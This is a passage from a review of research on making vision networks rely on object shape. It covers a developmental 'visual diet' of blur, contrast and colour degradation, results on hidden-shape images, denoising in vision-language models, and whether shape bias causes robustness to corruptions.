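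Full training succeeded, so the design of an ordinary ResNet-50 doesn't prevent it from learning to recognise hidden shapes. The training was short, at 1,000 steps of 32 pictures each. The five training scenes contain at most 3,120 pictures, so the model was trained on each one more than ten times.

These pictures all came from the same generation method and the same 16 classes, so the result can't show how the tuned model would do with hidden words, a shape it had never trained on, or another generator. ControlTrace often did badly on pictures from other control networks, so the tuned model might also struggle with another generator. A visual anagram or a picture hidden by matching dots would be an even larger change. Tuning may also have made the encoder worse on ordinary photographs, which would need a separate test.

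### The developmental visual diet

Infants see the world blurred, with weak contrast and little colour, and their vision takes years to mature. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network benefits from starting with similarly limited vision. They combined measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 into three curves, then degraded the training images to match the simulated age. All the test images were clear.

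For acuity, they blur each image. If the image is w pixels wide and the simulated acuity is v, written as a fraction such as 20/600, the width of the Gaussian blur is

σ = 4 · (20/600) · w / (100 · v)

A person with 20/600 vision has to stand 20 feet away to see what others see from 600 feet. In an image 224 pixels wide, this acuity corresponds to a blur of about 9 pixels, which removes fur and most inner contours. At normal adult acuity, 20/20, the blur is 0.3 pixels.

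For contrast, a program splits the image into its wave patterns and deletes every pattern whose power is below a threshold:

T = P_max · β · (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1)

P_max is the power of the strongest pattern, t is the simulated age in months, and C is contrast sensitivity at that age, from 0 to 1. The constant β sets the starting threshold, and λ sets how quickly it falls with age. The team set β to 0.0001 for two of its three main networks, which makes the threshold one ten-thousandth of P_max when C is 0. The threshold reaches zero when C is 1, so nothing is deleted from the image an adult would see.

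For colour, they lower the saturation, so the images are grey at birth and reach full colour in adulthood.

Training lasted 300 passes through the images. The three main networks aged at different speeds and had different contrast settings. DVD-S aged one month per pass and reached 25 years at the end of training. DVD-B aged two months per pass and reached 25 years after 150 passes, while DVD-P aged four months per pass and reached it after 75.

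#### Shape bias

On ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million images in 565 everyday categories, a standard ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 62.99%. DVD-P had a shape bias of 70% and a slightly higher accuracy of 65.03%. DVD-B reached a shape bias of 83% but lost 4.3 points of accuracy. DVD-S reached 90%, within the team's reported range for people. Shape bias also rose in eight other network designs, including two transformers, and in networks trained without labels.

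Lu and colleagues take the median shape bias across the 16 categories instead of pooling all the answers, so their figures aren't exactly comparable with those from other studies.

When the team showed the network the same degradations in random order, shape bias was clearly lower, so the order matters as well as the images. The team also trained networks with only some of the three changes. In this experiment, all three together gave a shape bias of 85%, contrast alone 73%, blur with colour 44% and blur alone 41%. Lu and colleagues conclude that the main driver is contrast rather than acuity. But the contrast change also removes most of the fine detail, because it deletes frequencies with low power, and photographs have much less power at high frequencies. It differs from blur mainly in keeping strong fine patterns, such as those along a sharp outline, and in deleting weak coarse ones.

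#### Corruptions and attacks

Lu and colleagues tested DVD-B on 16 corruptions at five strengths. At high strengths, it was about twice as accurate as the standard network under noise, blur and bad weather, and three to four times as accurate under compression, pixelation and similar damage. As Gaussian blur increased, its accuracy on objects and faces roughly followed that of 20 people.

A network trained on blurred images unsurprisingly does well on them. The noise results are more interesting because the diet contains no added noise. Still, a network that has learned to do without weak fine detail should be less affected when noise covers that detail.

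The network also resisted adversarial attacks better. Under the strongest setting of one standard attack, PGD, accuracy rose from 11% to 39%. These are weak attacks, since that setting allows each pixel to change by only 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a quarter of one step in an ordinary 256-level image. Networks with adversarial training did well against attacks like these but less well with noise. Under heavy impulse noise, which sets random pixels to extreme values, DVD-B was about twice as accurate as those networks. It also took less than a quarter of their computing time to train.

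#### Hidden shapes

The team then gave IllusionBench pictures to networks that had never trained on hidden shapes. The table shows percentages.

| Model | Shape recall |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 8.71 |
| ResNet-50, stylised training | 14.32 |
| ResNet-50, DVD-P | 16.43 |
| ResNet-50, DVD-S | 36.21 |
| CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder | 16.72 |
| Large vision transformer | 17.13 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12.47 |
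| GPT-4o | 15.17 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21.24 |

DVD-S identified about four times as many shapes as the standard ResNet-50. Its scene recall was 20.07%, compared with about 60% for most other models. Each network gives only one label per picture, so it can't identify both the shape and the scene. DVD-S identified neither in about 44% of the pictures. When it got one right, it was the shape 64% of the time.

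The comparison with the three VLMs is less fair than it looks because their prompt may not have asked them to find the hidden shape. The paper's main text says the team explicitly prompted them to spot it, but according to the methods section, the prompt told them to act as an ImageNet classifier and choose one of 1,000 labels, without mentioning a hidden shape. A VLM that answered with an object from the village was following this instruction. The scores reflect what these models name first, so they don't show that DVD-S would still be better at finding shapes if the prompt asked the VLMs to look for them.

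The 73% from fine-tuned CLIP isn't comparable with DVD-S's 36.21% either. CLIP had trained on similar pictures and chose among 16 shapes, while DVD-S had trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs and chose among 1,000 labels. DVD-S's result is more impressive in one respect, because the model can't have achieved it by learning how a particular generator hides shapes.

A simpler explanation for the gain is that DVD-S may have learned to ignore fine detail because it was trained mostly on degraded images. Blurring, which removes fine detail, raised several models' scores on hidden shapes in *Illusory VQA*. Testing the standard ResNet-50 on blurred IllusionBench images would show how much of the difference this explains.

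### Denoising inside vision-language models

All these networks are encoders or classifiers. In a VLM, training can also change how the language model uses the encoder's features. Parikh and colleagues do this during the stage in which a VLM learns to follow instructions about pictures. The encoder stays frozen. A small network converts its features into tokens z, and the method damages some of these before they reach the language model. Patches that stand out in the picture get random noise ε:

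z′ = (1 − τ) · z + τ · ε

The strength τ varies from patch to patch. For less conspicuous patches, the method replaces the whole token with a placeholder. A small decoder then has to recover the clean features from a middle layer of the language model, where earlier work found that visual information is often strongest. Two further training goals keep similar patches similar and different patches distinct. The decoder and the noise are used only during training, so answering takes no extra time.

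Parikh and colleagues tested three VLMs on 18 benchmarks. They report better answers on ordinary images, and higher accuracy with smaller drops under moderate and severe corruption. Since the encoder is frozen, it can't have learned to extract more shape, so the gain must come from how the language model uses the encoder's features. The benchmarks cover questions about documents, charts and everyday scenes, but none measures shape use, so the method may improve robustness without changing which cues the model relies on. It also seems unlikely to help the model recognize a hidden cat that the encoder's features don't capture.

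### Whether shape use causes robustness

Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2018 that increasing shape bias improves robustness. This is plausible because noise, blur and odd colours damage an outline less than they damage a texture such as fur. The developmental diet provides the best support for the idea so far. Shape bias rose from DVD-P to DVD-B to DVD-S, and so did robustness to most corruptions. Contrast training increased both shape bias and robustness the most.

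The gains in robustness and shape bias could, however, have the same cause. The diet trains a network to work without fine, faint detail. The network will then cope better with noise, whatever coarse cue it uses instead, even a patch of colour or the average brightness of the background. It will also score higher on shape bias, because the textures in cue-conflict images depend more on fine detail than the outlines do. In that case, training a network to use shape by some other method might not make it more robust.

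Other results show that networks with a stronger shape bias aren't always better at recognising shapes. In tests by Kim and colleagues, adversarial training raised ResNet-50's shape bias but made it worse at recognising shapes. Hendrycks and colleagues' adversarially trained network also did worse than the standard one on renditions, where shape should have helped. The two groups may not have used the same network, so this is only suggestive. The stylised ResNet-50 is a clearer case. Lu and colleagues describe it as one of the most shape-biased networks by the usual score, yet it identified only 14.32% of the hidden shapes.

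Lin and colleagues provide the most telling example, though they weren't testing this question. Their larger collection was for recognising materials, a task that depends on texture and for which an object's outline is of limited use. Stylised training still made the network more robust to corruptions. The benefit more likely came from training on each label in many different colours and patterns than from a switch to object shape, which can't have been the main cause. That variety would also explain why photographs worked as well as paintings.

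Relying on shape most clearly helps a model when other cues are missing or misleading. If the buildings in a village scene form a cat, a network can recognize the cat only by its shape, and a line drawing of a cat has no fur texture to help. For noisy and blurred images, a general tolerance for lost detail explains the evidence at least as well as reliance on shape does. Relying on shape could even be a disadvantage when an object has an unusual shape, since a car built like a hot dog has the outline of the wrong class.

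A direct test would be to use the developmental diet to train a network that can't use an object's overall shape, such as BagNet-9, which is limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels. If that network also became much more robust to noise, using shape couldn't be necessary for the gain. Visual anagrams could test whether DVD-S recognises the arrangement of parts or only a few coarse contours.
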